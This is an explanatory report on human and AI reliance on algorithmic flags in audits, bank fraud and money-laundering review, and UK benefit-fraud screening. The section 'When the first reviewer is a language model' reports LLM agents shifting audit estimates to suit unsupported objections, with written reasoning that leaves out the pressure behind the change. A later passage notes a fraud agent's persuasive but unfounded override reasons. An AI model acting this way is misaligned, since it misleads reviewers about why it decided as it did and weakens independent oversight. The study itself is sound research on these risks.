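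With the brief memo, managers again proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. With the detailed memo, they relied more on the AI system and less on the specialist, so the two had about the same influence. If this working paper's result holds, a firm could reduce auditors' aversion to AI evidence by documenting its system's methods better, although auditors would also become more critical of its human experts.

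### Learning systems, auditors' input and threatened skills

Auditors also distinguish between kinds of algorithm. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) asked auditors to evaluate a client's valuation of a patent, which differed from the value produced by the audit firm's algorithm. Some auditors read that the algorithm could learn from new information, and others read that it was static. The economic information they received also made a key input more uncertain for some auditors than for others.

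When uncertainty was high, auditors proposed larger adjustments if the algorithm could learn than if it was static. Higher uncertainty reduced their reliance on the static algorithm, but there was no sign that it reduced their reliance on the learning one.

In a second experiment, participants playing accounting managers valued the patent themselves before seeing the algorithm's figure. The usual measure of reliance in such a design is the weight of advice:

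$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates €5 million, sees advice of €7 million and moves to €6 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants again relied more on the learning algorithm when uncertainty was high. The researchers recruited these participants online and screened them for a business degree, according to *Study* (2025), an account of the published paper by Gies Business, the University of Illinois business school.

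The preference for learning algorithms is somewhat surprising, because practitioners often complain that such systems are black boxes. But the participants were responding to a description of the system rather than a record of good predictions. A firm could therefore get reviewers to rely more on its system by calling it adaptive, even if it had not become more accurate. Learning can also go wrong, as when feedback made the ledger detector tested by Gronewald and colleagues concentrate on anomalies it already found.

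Another possible remedy is to let auditors provide some of the AI system's input, so that they have more control over it. Commerford and others tested this in *Control Issues* (2024). *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) reports that the effect depended on auditors' external locus of control, the extent to which they believe that outside forces determine what happens to them. Letting auditors provide input could make the evidence less independent, since an auditor who already accepts management's assumptions might enter them into the system that is supposed to test them.

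Some experienced auditors may give less weight to AI-supported advice because it threatens their professional standing. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) asked highly experienced auditors to rank their skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. The auditors then wrote about why either their strongest or their weakest skills mattered, before assessing a discount rate that management had proposed for valuing an asset.

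The discount rate converts future money into today's value. A payment of €1 million due in ten years is worth about €463,000 today at 8 percent but only €386,000 at 10 percent. In every version of the case, a human valuation specialist warned that management's rate was aggressive. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent and were more willing to accept management's aggressive rate. Writing about their strongest skills removed this effect, and in a second experiment it led auditors to give AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may be self-protection.

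That fits the results, but the exercise needs another test before firms adopt it. The specialist's advice was sound in every version, so relying on it more was always an improvement. An auditor who feels more secure might also be more willing to accept bad advice.

### From estimates to flags

All of these experiments concern estimates, not transaction flags. With an estimate, the firm's evidence supports an alternative figure, so the auditor knows how far management's figure is from it. A flag comes with no alternative figure, so the effect sizes from these experiments can't be applied to flags.

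A convincing explanation from management may also influence how auditors treat anomaly flags. If the wholesaler's sales director produces an orderly file for Keller's €480,000 entry, an auditor might dismiss an AI system's flag more readily than the same doubt raised by a forensic accountant. The estimate experiments make this plausible, but they did not test it.

Errors could make the aversion stronger. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) found that a record of high but imperfect accuracy increased reliance on algorithms less than on human advisers, and that this gap was wider for financial reporting decisions than for operating decisions. A detector whose flags are 96 percent false alarms is far less accurate than the algorithms in that study, but auditors would also have a good reason to give each of its flags little weight.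 In the loan-loss experiment, by contrast, the wording gave auditors no reason to prefer the human specialist.

In the estimate experiments, the AI system also gave the auditor evidence to consider in every case. An anomaly detector leaves most ledger entries unflagged, so these experiments could not show whether auditors become complacent about those entries.

### Errors that reviewers let through

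In its review of earlier work, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, such as reporting an honest entry as suspicious because it has a high score. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as an auditor would if she approved the wholesaler's revenue because the detector had passed over 32 small false sales.

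The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both kinds from aviation and monitoring tasks in which people used older, non-AI automated systems. Medical experiments have found large errors of commission. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

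*Bias in the Loop* tested a task closer to checking financial records. Its 2,784 participants looked at tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and checked figures that an AI system had extracted. They could accept each figure or mark it as wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, participants were less likely to correct errors when correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

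Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a similar failure among more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

The evidence on auditors is less direct. Seethamraju and Hecimovic's qualitative study of automation bias, complacency and loss of skill in audit firms found that firms were prepared to manage these risks through controlled use of AI tools and training for early-career auditors. This suggests that firms recognise the risks, but a qualitative study can't measure how many errors their auditors miss.

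Researchers could measure neglect of unflagged entries by planting wrongful entries that score below a detector's cut-off, then comparing auditors who have the detector's list with auditors who don't. They would have to account for limited time, since an auditor who can review only 100 entries is right to choose mostly flagged ones, though she would be mistaken to treat the unflagged entries as tested.

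Some reported automation bias may reflect participants' lack of interest in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts tasks suited to their work, and the few that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The radiologists are an important exception, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent automation bias.

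The work that follows a decision may explain when each error occurs. An auditor who accepts the AI system's higher allowance has to argue with management, while a teacher who accepts a grade can move on to the next paper. In both cases, reviewers tended to make the choice that left them less work. The studies differ in many other ways and did not test this idea. If this explanation is right, auditors would tend to discount a detector's flags, which create work, and trust it when it doesn't flag an entry, which saves work, so they would investigate less.

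### Fraud analysts and explanations of scores

Two experiments tested professional fraud analysts on real payments. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three analysts and an online retailer's fraud model. The analysts reviewed only payments the model was uncertain about. They first saw the payment data alone, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with the six features that contributed most to the score.

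These explanations came from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME uses a simpler model to approximate the original model's behaviour near a single payment. TreeInterpreter adds up how the score changes along the path through each decision tree.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 44.6 |
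| With SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 43.0 |

The researchers chose a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent, so the analysts' accuracy with the score alone was no better than chance. The table suggests that the score made them faster but less accurate, and that adding explanations restored most of the lost accuracy. However, the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

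Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen before. This time 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, matching the rate among payments the analysts reviewed in their regular work. Each condition had 500 payments, and analysts could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague, as they could at work. In two new placebo conditions, the explanation listed random features in one and useless features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, in the other.

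Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, a payment of amount $v$ counts as follows:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\sum_{\text{missed frauds}} 3v \;+ \sum_{\text{honest payments declined}} 0.8v}{\sum_{\text{all honest payments}} 4v}$$

Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining an honest one costs an expected $80 in current and future sales. An honest payment counts as $400 in the denominator because the customer may buy again.

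| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

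The score now made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce regret. The three real kinds of explanation, taken together, slowed analysts down again and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. An analyst who approved every payment without looking would be 85 percent accurate, higher than any result in the table. If fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, this analyst's regret would also be higher than any in the table, at about 13 percent. Of the results in the table, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret.

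The new fraud rate explains only part of the change between the two experiments. If the analysts had kept their error rates from the first experiment but only 15 percent of payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77 percent with data alone, 72 percent with the score and 78 to 80 percent with explanations. The figure for data alone almost matches the second experiment's result, but analysts with the score achieved 82 percent. The main result that failed to repeat was therefore the analysts' poor performance with the score in the first experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have performed worse because the sample contained far more fraud than they expected. Chance could also have contributed, since that condition included only 200 payments.

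Explanations did make the analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 36 percent of the time with LIME, but LIME did not make them less likely to ask a senior colleague for help. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on users' ratings, such as Lodhi's.

The experiment had only three analysts, too few to represent their profession. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the fall from 49 to 39 percent in the share caught could be chance or a real harm. The experiment is better evidence that these explanations failed to help than that they did no harm.

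Later work has not settled the question. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulations of the same fraud task, found mixed evidence and concluded that a study with users was still necessary. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations from language models in 6,400 trials of other prediction tasks. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI prediction (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = 0.44). Participants relied most on predictions with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations, and less on those with extremely persuasive ones.

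*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found a related problem in an AI agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from a classifier's verdict. When the agent did depart from the verdict, its coherent reasons created misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgment.

*Trusting the Tool* reviews earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make verifying the output easier than doing the task alone. For a suspicious sale, a list of influential features rarely makes verification that easy, though a link to the missing delivery record might.

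### Deciding first, checking and showing uncertainty

The best-tested remedy for automation bias is to ask people for their own decision before they see the AI system's recommendation. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can defer to the system. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which the technique reduced over-reliance.

The benefit of deciding first depends on what people see next. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that addressed a person's initial decision and argued that the AI system's choice was better. Over-reliance was about as high as with ordinary explanations, and the researchers suspect that the direct comparison was persuasive enough to cancel that benefit. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of security analysts who investigate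 alerts, warns that delaying a recommendation may instead lead experienced analysts who distrust AI to ignore good advice.

Having auditors decide before they see the system's output is also harder with flags than with estimates. An auditor can estimate an allowance before seeing the system's figure, but if her list contains only flagged entries, she knows the detector classified each one as unusual. A firm could mix unflagged entries into the list and hide the scores until she has recorded her judgment. Reviewing the unflagged entries would take some of her time, but it would also provide some evidence about what the detector misses.

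Less evidence supports mandatory verification. Huang and colleagues propose that an accountant first record an independent estimate, then see AI output linked to its sources, check the evidence and reasoning, and write a conclusion. They state that they have not shown that this sequence improves judgment. They also warn that an initial mistake could anchor later judgments and that compulsory checks could become a formality.

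*Bias in the Loop* suggests that people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort. If so, a form that only dissenting reviewers have to complete could discourage dissent. A firm that wants written reasons should therefore ask for them whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output.

Showing reviewers how uncertain a system is also remains a proposal for these tasks. Huang and colleagues include it in their sequence, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among potential remedies. For a flagged entry, it might be useful to tell the reviewer that about 4 in 100 entries with similar scores have proved wrongful. But selective labels could make a figure from the firm's own records misleading. A language model's stated confidence would be no substitute unless someone had compared such statements with outcomes.

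### When the first reviewer is a language model

A firm can also have a language model assess an account before a person reviews the result, and the reviewer's opinion may then influence the model. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this with twelve combinations of model and settings, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the smaller, openly available Gemma and Qwen models.

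Each model played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one case, management had recorded an allowance for doubtful debts of $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2.0 million. After the model gave its own estimate, it received a message that the engagement partner, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) considered the estimate too high or too low. The message included no argument or new evidence. Under auditing standards, an unsupported objection from the client should carry no weight.

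Wang measured how far each estimate moved as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the midpoint of the audit team's range. Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the partner's objection produced a significant change in nine of the twelve settings. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the additional movement averaged 24 percent of the gap, or about $265,000 on the doubtful-debt case. For GPT-6 Astra, it was about 1 percent and could have been chance. The colleague and the outside reviewer each produced significant changes in seven settings.

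The CFO had much less success in lowering estimates. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved towards management's figure at the CFO's request. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials, and Qwen in about a quarter. When the CFO or the partner added a hint about a job or promotion, the models changed their estimates less and referred the matter upwards more often. The praise in those messages may partly explain the smaller changes, since Wang could not fully separate its effect from that of the inducement.

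The GPT-6 models and Opus almost always moved towards a larger allowance, the cautious choice, while Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and one of the two Qwen settings moved both ways. A partner who thought an estimate was too high could therefore push some models towards management's figure without giving a reason.

Human review is a weaker second check when a model changes its estimate to suit the reviewer, because the two opinions are no longer independent. The written record may not show why the estimate changed. Models that changed their estimates usually derived the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases, so someone reading the file later would see a reasoned estimate that happened to agree with the partner's.

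The experiment had no correct answers and no human participants, so it can't show whether the models judged better or worse than auditors would have. It also tested only one objection at a time. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a pilot study, similarly found that the stated source of a false finding affected how AI agents responded to it.

Wang proposes logging every challenge and instructing models to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence. The instruction is untested, and it must not stop models from changing their estimates for good reasons. The models in this experiment did respond to evidence. When management's explanation came with three supporting documents, their first estimates were significantly closer to management's figure in eleven of the twelve settings, by 10 to 70 percent of the gap.

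## Records from audit firms and banks

Experiments show how an auditor responds to a flag in an invented case. Audit firms' records could show whether real audits improve when firms use AI, but outsiders see mostly indirect evidence, such as whom the firms hire, which financial statements their clients later correct, and what regulators find in a sample of audits. Banks know more about what happens after a flag, but their records of closed alerts and declined payments are easy to misread.

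### AI hiring and corrected accounts

Audit firms don't publish which audits they use a detector on, so researchers have used the hiring of AI specialists as a substitute. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, analysed more than 310,000 CVs from the 36 largest audit firms in the United States, covering 2010 to 2019. They identified AI workers by terms common in AI job adverts, such as "machine learning" and "TensorFlow". They tested whether firms that had increased their share of AI workers over three years had fewer restatements among their clients. A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, so it often means that an auditor approved misstated figures.

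The table shows the changes that went with an increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers.

| Outcome | Associated change |
|---|---:|
| Likelihood of any restatement | −5.0% |
| Likelihood of a restatement involving revenue or accruals | −1.9% |
| Likelihood of a material restatement | −1.4% |
| Likelihood of a restatement-related investigation by the US securities regulator | −0.3% |
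| Audit fees after one, two and three years | −0.9%, −1.5%, −2.1% |
| Accounting staff after three and four years | −3.6%, −7.1% |
| Junior staff after three and four years | −5.7%, −11.8% |

Several details make it more plausible that AI contributed to the fall in restatements. The association was much stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, when firms used less AI. It did not appear for general software and data skills, or for AI workers at the client rather than the auditor. Fedyk and colleagues interviewed 17 audit partners, who named better detection of anomalies and fraud as one way AI improves audits, though partners have an interest in saying that their firms' investments work.

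Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used more than 407,000 CVs from 648 offices of 163 US audit firms between 2011 and 2019 to compare offices before and after their first AI hire with offices that had no AI employees. Offices with AI employees gave more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business and whether those clients' internal controls worked. Their clients were also less likely to have the most serious kind of restatement, in which a company warns investors not to rely on its earlier accounts.

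### Other explanations for the improvement

Neither study observed an auditor using a detector. An AI specialist might build a ledger model, a lease-reading program, or a tool that no audit team adopts. The studies therefore can't show whether auditors followed up more flags or whether those flags pointed to real problems.

A firm that can afford AI specialists may also be improving its training, hiring better managers and reviewing difficult audits more closely. Law and Shen compared each office with itself over time, which removes constant differences between offices, such as a culture of careful work, but not the effect of a new office head who brings in both AI and stricter reviews.

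Law and Shen tried to address this problem by using the local supply of AI talent as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects AI hiring but should affect the outcome only through that hiring. An office in a city with many AI specialists can hire one more easily, whether or not its audits are improving. The results held up, but the method fails if those cities have other advantages that also improve audits, such as a larger supply of skilled data analysts. The researchers controlled for local conditions, but no set of controls can completely rule out such advantages.

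Restatements are also an imperfect measure of audit quality because companies restate their accounts only after someone discovers a misstatement. If an auditor misses a fraud and nobody else finds it, there is no restatement. The selective labels problem therefore affects published accounts as well as ledger entries. A better detector could reduce restatements by catching errors before publication, or increase them by exposing errors in earlier years.

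The two studies also differ on where to look for an effect. Fedyk and colleagues' results weakened substantially when they measured AI hiring by office, because firms concentrate their AI workers in a few teams. Law and Shen argue that the office still matters, because partners told them that headquarters develops the tools but local offices usually decide whether to use them. Their argument is reasonable, but an office can use a central tool without hiring its own AI specialist, and the comparison would then count it as an office without AI.

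### Fewer auditors, or more?

Junior staff do much of the work of following up flagged anomalies, so the number of auditors affects oversight. If AI lets a firm cut its junior staff, the firm may have more flagged anomalies and fewer people to examine them.

Fedyk and colleagues concluded that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors". Law and Shen found instead that offices which hired an AI employee had 4.3 percent more auditor jobs afterwards than they otherwise would have had, mostly at junior and middle levels. Their basic comparison is a difference in differences:

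$$\text{effect} = \ln\frac{\text{auditors after}_{\text{AI offices}}}{\text{auditors before}_{\text{AI offices}}} - \ln\frac{\text{auditors after}_{\text{other offices}}}{\text{auditors before}_{\text{other offices}}}$$

Suppose both groups start with an average of 100 auditors per office. If the AI offices grow to 110 and the others to 105.5, the effect is about 0.042, which means the AI offices end up about 4.3 percent larger than if they had grown like the others. This comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. That assumption might fail if, for example, an office hired an AI specialist because it was already expanding.

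Law and Shen also re-examined the earlier result and noted that Fedyk and colleagues measured the growth rate of auditor jobs, which can fall while the number of jobs is still rising. They found that the result may not hold unless the analysis controls for both firm size and membership of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). These two variables are highly correlated (0.7), and including both may make the effect of AI look more statistically certain than it is.

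The studies also disagree on fees. Law and Shen found no evidence that audits became cheaper, and the partners they interviewed blamed the cost of AI, higher pay and auditing standards that still require the same work. Both datasets end in 2019, before firms had generative AI, so neither study can show what is happening to audit staff now. The studies' agreement on audit quality is more persuasive than either study's result on jobs, but both quality findings rely on similar measures of AI hiring and share the weaknesses of those measures.

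### What firms test before releasing a tool

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated tools, a process that covers choosing, testing, approving and maintaining them. The FRC's *Thematic Review*, published in June 2025, describes the firms' practices in 2024. It covers tools ranging from simple data analytics to machine learning that scores every journal entry or sale.

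All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable output from its input. For example, a firm could run the tool on data with known correct outputs or have someone review the code. Firms often piloted a tool before full release, some of them on lower-risk audits. The specialists who write a firm's audit procedures also took part in certification.

These tests can catch a program that drops rows or adds up a column incorrectly. They are less useful for an anomaly detector, because "reliable output" is much harder to define for a ranking. A nearest-neighbour detector can calculate every distance correctly and still rank Keller's false sale below thousands of rent payments. To learn how often this happens, a firm could plant different types of anomaly in several ledgers and measure recall for each type, as Gronewald and colleagues did. The FRC's description of the firms'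 testing does not mention measuring this.

Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. The others said they covered these in training and guidance, where an auditor under pressure may be less likely to look. All the firms expected the audit team to check that a tool's input data were complete and accurate, but some did not state this explicitly on the form. A detector could therefore pass every central test and then be run on a ledger that is missing the top-side adjustments.

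Tools that a team builds for a single audit usually bypass central certification. Most firms required the team to complete a template showing why the tool was reliable and suitable, but the wording of some templates suggested that this was optional.

The firms acknowledged that their existing procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI, such as unsuitable training data or output that auditors can't interpret. The FRC urged them to make their planned changes as soon as possible because audit teams were already using AI tools. Auditors may therefore have used some machine-learning detectors in real audits under procedures designed for ordinary software.

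### What firms monitor afterwards

The FRC found that none of the six firms had formal monitoring to measure how its tools affected audit quality. After releasing tools, firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. Such a target could do harm, since a team can meet it by running the detector and quickly clearing every flag.

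Most firms recertified a tool only when somebody changed it. One required recertification at least every three years, and two asked the person responsible for each tool to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or problems. Software changes alone are a poor trigger for retesting an anomaly detector, because its performance also depends on the client's data. If the machine-parts wholesaler replaces its sales system, the detector may flag thousands of ordinary entries even though its software has not changed.

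For each flag, an audit firm could use its auditors' existing records to track what evidence the auditor obtained, how long the work took and whether it led to a correction. The firm could then roughly estimate precision and check whether auditors investigate the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. It could not estimate recall, because the data would not cover anomalies that the system failed to flag.

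The FRC's review does not give the precision, recall or false-alarm share of any firm's tools, and no audit firm appears to publish these figures for a detector in live use. Firms may have some of the figures internally, but without formal monitoring of audit quality, they would struggle to show that their detectors help auditors find misstatements they would otherwise miss.

In early September 2026, the FRC's list of thematic studies, *Audit Thematic Reviews*, still included no follow-up to the certification review. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that inspectors increasingly see AI-enabled techniques such as transaction scoring, but saw only limited use of generative AI in the past year. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC issued guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which can carry out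 a series of tasks by itself. The FRC also plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI, but that review may not cover the older machine-learning models that score journal entries.

### Journal testing in inspections

Inspectors see individual audit files, so they can judge how well the auditors tested journal entries. The FRC inspected 116 audits in 2025/26. Journal testing was one of the six areas it examined most often, but not one of the six with the most significant findings, which included asset values and revenue.

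The FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, published in October 2025, gives more detail on the two previous inspection cycles at the twelve largest firms. In one key finding, auditors had not obtained enough evidence about management override. They had tested journal entries inadequately and done too little work on consolidation entries, which combine the accounts of a group's companies. These are often top-side adjustments, which a detector run only on the individual companies' ledgers would miss. The regulator also praised auditors who used data analytics and client-specific risk criteria to choose which entries to test.

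Weak journal testing was more prominent among cases that reached the FRC's enforcement staff. According to Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, the regulator had 16 cases during the year in Constructive Engagement, a process that requires a firm to correct its failings without a full investigation. Seven cases involved weak journal entry testing, compared with nine for quality control procedures and four for revenue recognition. The most common causes across all the weaknesses were inadequate guidance and training, too little scepticism and poor documentation.

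These two sets of records are compatible because enforcement staff see audits in which something already appears to have gone wrong. Neither shows how often journal testing fails across all audits, or whether the auditors in the weak cases used machine learning. Inspectors assess whether auditors did enough work and recorded it properly. An auditor could test a sensible selection of entries, document the work well and still miss a fraud that the inspector also misses.

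The FRC reports that some firms now look for curiosity and a willingness to question in job candidates, partly because staff may rely too much on automated output. It is too early to tell whether this makes auditors more likely to follow up a flag.

### From a bank alert to a report

Banks search for suspicious payments to stop fraud before the money leaves and to find signs that customers are laundering the proceeds of crime. Analysts review alerts for both purposes, but the outcomes they record mean different things in each.

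Suppose a café usually deposits about €3,000 in cash a week, then deposits €48,000 over two weeks. A rule or model raises a money-laundering alert, usually after the deposits have gone through. An analyst compares the deposits with the customer's history and stated business, and may find that the café ran a stall at a festival. If that explains the cash, the analyst closes the alert and records the reason. Otherwise, the analyst passes the alert to an investigator, who may examine linked accounts, request invoices and check who owns the business.

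If the suspicion remains, a responsible officer decides whether to file a suspicious-activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects these reports and shares them with investigators. The bank does not have to prove a crime, and it may never learn whether its suspicion was correct. It generally can't tell the customer about the report, because a warning could help a criminal hide money or evidence.

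A fraud alert on a card payment needs a much faster decision. The bank's system scores the payment while the customer waits, and may approve it, decline it or ask for further proof of identity. The bank can hold some transfers while an analyst calls the customer. Customers later report many of the frauds that got through.

### The 90 percent claim

The common claim that more than 90 percent of money-laundering alerts are false should be treated as unverified unless it comes with a source that gives the number of alerts, the period and the definition of "false". The rate will vary with the type of customer, the country and the bank's cut-off for raising an alert. Claims from companies that sell alert-reduction software deserve extra caution because a high figure helps them sell it.

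Even a careful count would have to allow for the fact that a closed alert doesn't prove the customer innocent. An analyst closes an alert when the available evidence doesn't support a suspicion, and that evidence may be thin. The analyst usually sees the bank's side of a payment but not what happens after the money reaches another bank. The café's festival story may also be false. If three analysts accepted it without checking it, a fourth may be reassured by their decisions.

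The count can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical bank receives 10,000 alerts, of which 600 involve laundering. Its analysts recognise 300 of the 600 and also report 100 innocent customers.

| | Laundering | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Closed | 300 | 9,300 | 9,600 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Analysts at the bank closed 96 percent of the alerts, and a manager might call this the share of false alarms. The true share is slightly lower, at 94 percent, so the claim that "over 90 percent are false" would be correct at this bank. But the analysts also closed half of the alerts that involved laundering, and the records don't show which ones those were. A manager who assumed that every closed alert was innocent would conclude that the analysts had missed nothing.

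The mistake can spread if the bank uses those decisions to train a supervised model that ranks or closes future alerts. The training data would include 300 laundering cases labelled as innocent, so the model might learn to dismiss the kinds of laundering that analysts fail to recognise. It would appear to work well because the bank would judge it by how closely it matched the analysts' decisions.

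A bank can check for this by giving a random sample of closed alerts to a second team that doesn't know the first decision. It can also review some payments just below the cut-off. Both checks would find some mistakes, but a second analyst with the same limited information may believe the same false explanation. Evidence from another bank or from the police would be more useful, though the bank often can't get it.

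### What would have happened to a declined payment

A bank rarely learns whether a payment it declined was legitimate, because the payment never goes through and the bank can't see how it would have turned out. Complaints are a poor substitute, since many honest customers don't call and a thief may call posing as the customer.

The most direct solution is to let through a small random sample of the payments the model would normally decline. Suppose 50,000 payments a month score above the cut-off and the bank approves 1 percent of them, or 500. Over the following months, customers report 60 of these as fraudulent. The estimated precision is 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 15 percent, so about 44,000 of the 50,000 payments were probably honest. If the average fraudulent payment was €150, the test cost about €9,000.

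The bank can reduce the cost by approving a smaller share of large payments, as long as it knows each payment's chance of approval. If payment $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of entering the sample, the bank can estimate the total number of frauds above the cut-off by giving each fraud in the sample a weight of $1/p_i$:

$$\text{estimated frauds} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{frauds in sample}} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A fraud with a 2 percent chance of approval counts as 50 frauds, and one with a 0.2 percent chance counts as 500. The drawback is that a single large fraud with such a low chance of approval can change the estimate considerably. Some customers also fail to notice or report fraud, so the estimate would still be somewhat too low.

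The test is hard to justify if it lets a thief empty somebody's savings account, even if the bank refunds the money. A bank could limit the test to small card payments, but it would then learn nothing about large transfers. Banks also have a good reason not to publish their recall for each type of fraud, because criminals could use the figures to choose the type a bank is worst at detecting. Banks could instead give these figures confidentially to a supervisor, along with the proportion of declined payments that proved legitimate in random tests.

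## Fraud detection in public payments

Much of the evidence about mistaken flags on benefit claims and other public payments comes from official statistics, court cases, interviews and public inquiries. Governments tend to hold inquiries into systems that have gone badly wrong, so these records are good evidence of how harm happens but not of how common it is.

### Scoring a request for an advance

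Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age. While new claimants wait several weeks for their first payment, the Department for Work and Pensions will lend them up to the estimated amount of that payment. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

Claimants once had to attend an appointment where staff checked their circumstances before paying a Universal Credit (UC) advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then allowed online applications, which made fraud easy. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that government auditors suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

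Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a supervised fraud model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes a classifier trained on the characteristics of past claims and the outcomes of past requests. The classifier estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. The department withholds the type of model, the data sets and the number of requests processed, saying that publishing them could help criminals.

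If the score is above a cut-off, the department holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The caseworker may ask the claimant for more evidence, then approves or declines the advance. Caseworkers don't see the score, and nobody tells them that the model flagged the request. The department also sends them some requests that the model rated low-risk. A claimant who is refused can appeal or apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end the Universal Credit claim.

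### What the £4.4 million counts

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports the department's estimate that the model saved £4.4 million from 2022–23 to 2024–25. Over three years, caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, according to a letter to Parliament quoted by Trendall. That is about £630 per rejection, close to the average advance, so the department seems to have counted roughly the full value of each refused advance as a saving. The true saving would be lower if some of the 7,000 applicants were honest, or if some applied again and got the money.

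The department has no estimate of the model's cost because it can't separate that from its other spending on data analytics. The saving is only about 0.1 percent of the £4.5 billion that the department attributes to all its counter-fraud work over the same three years.

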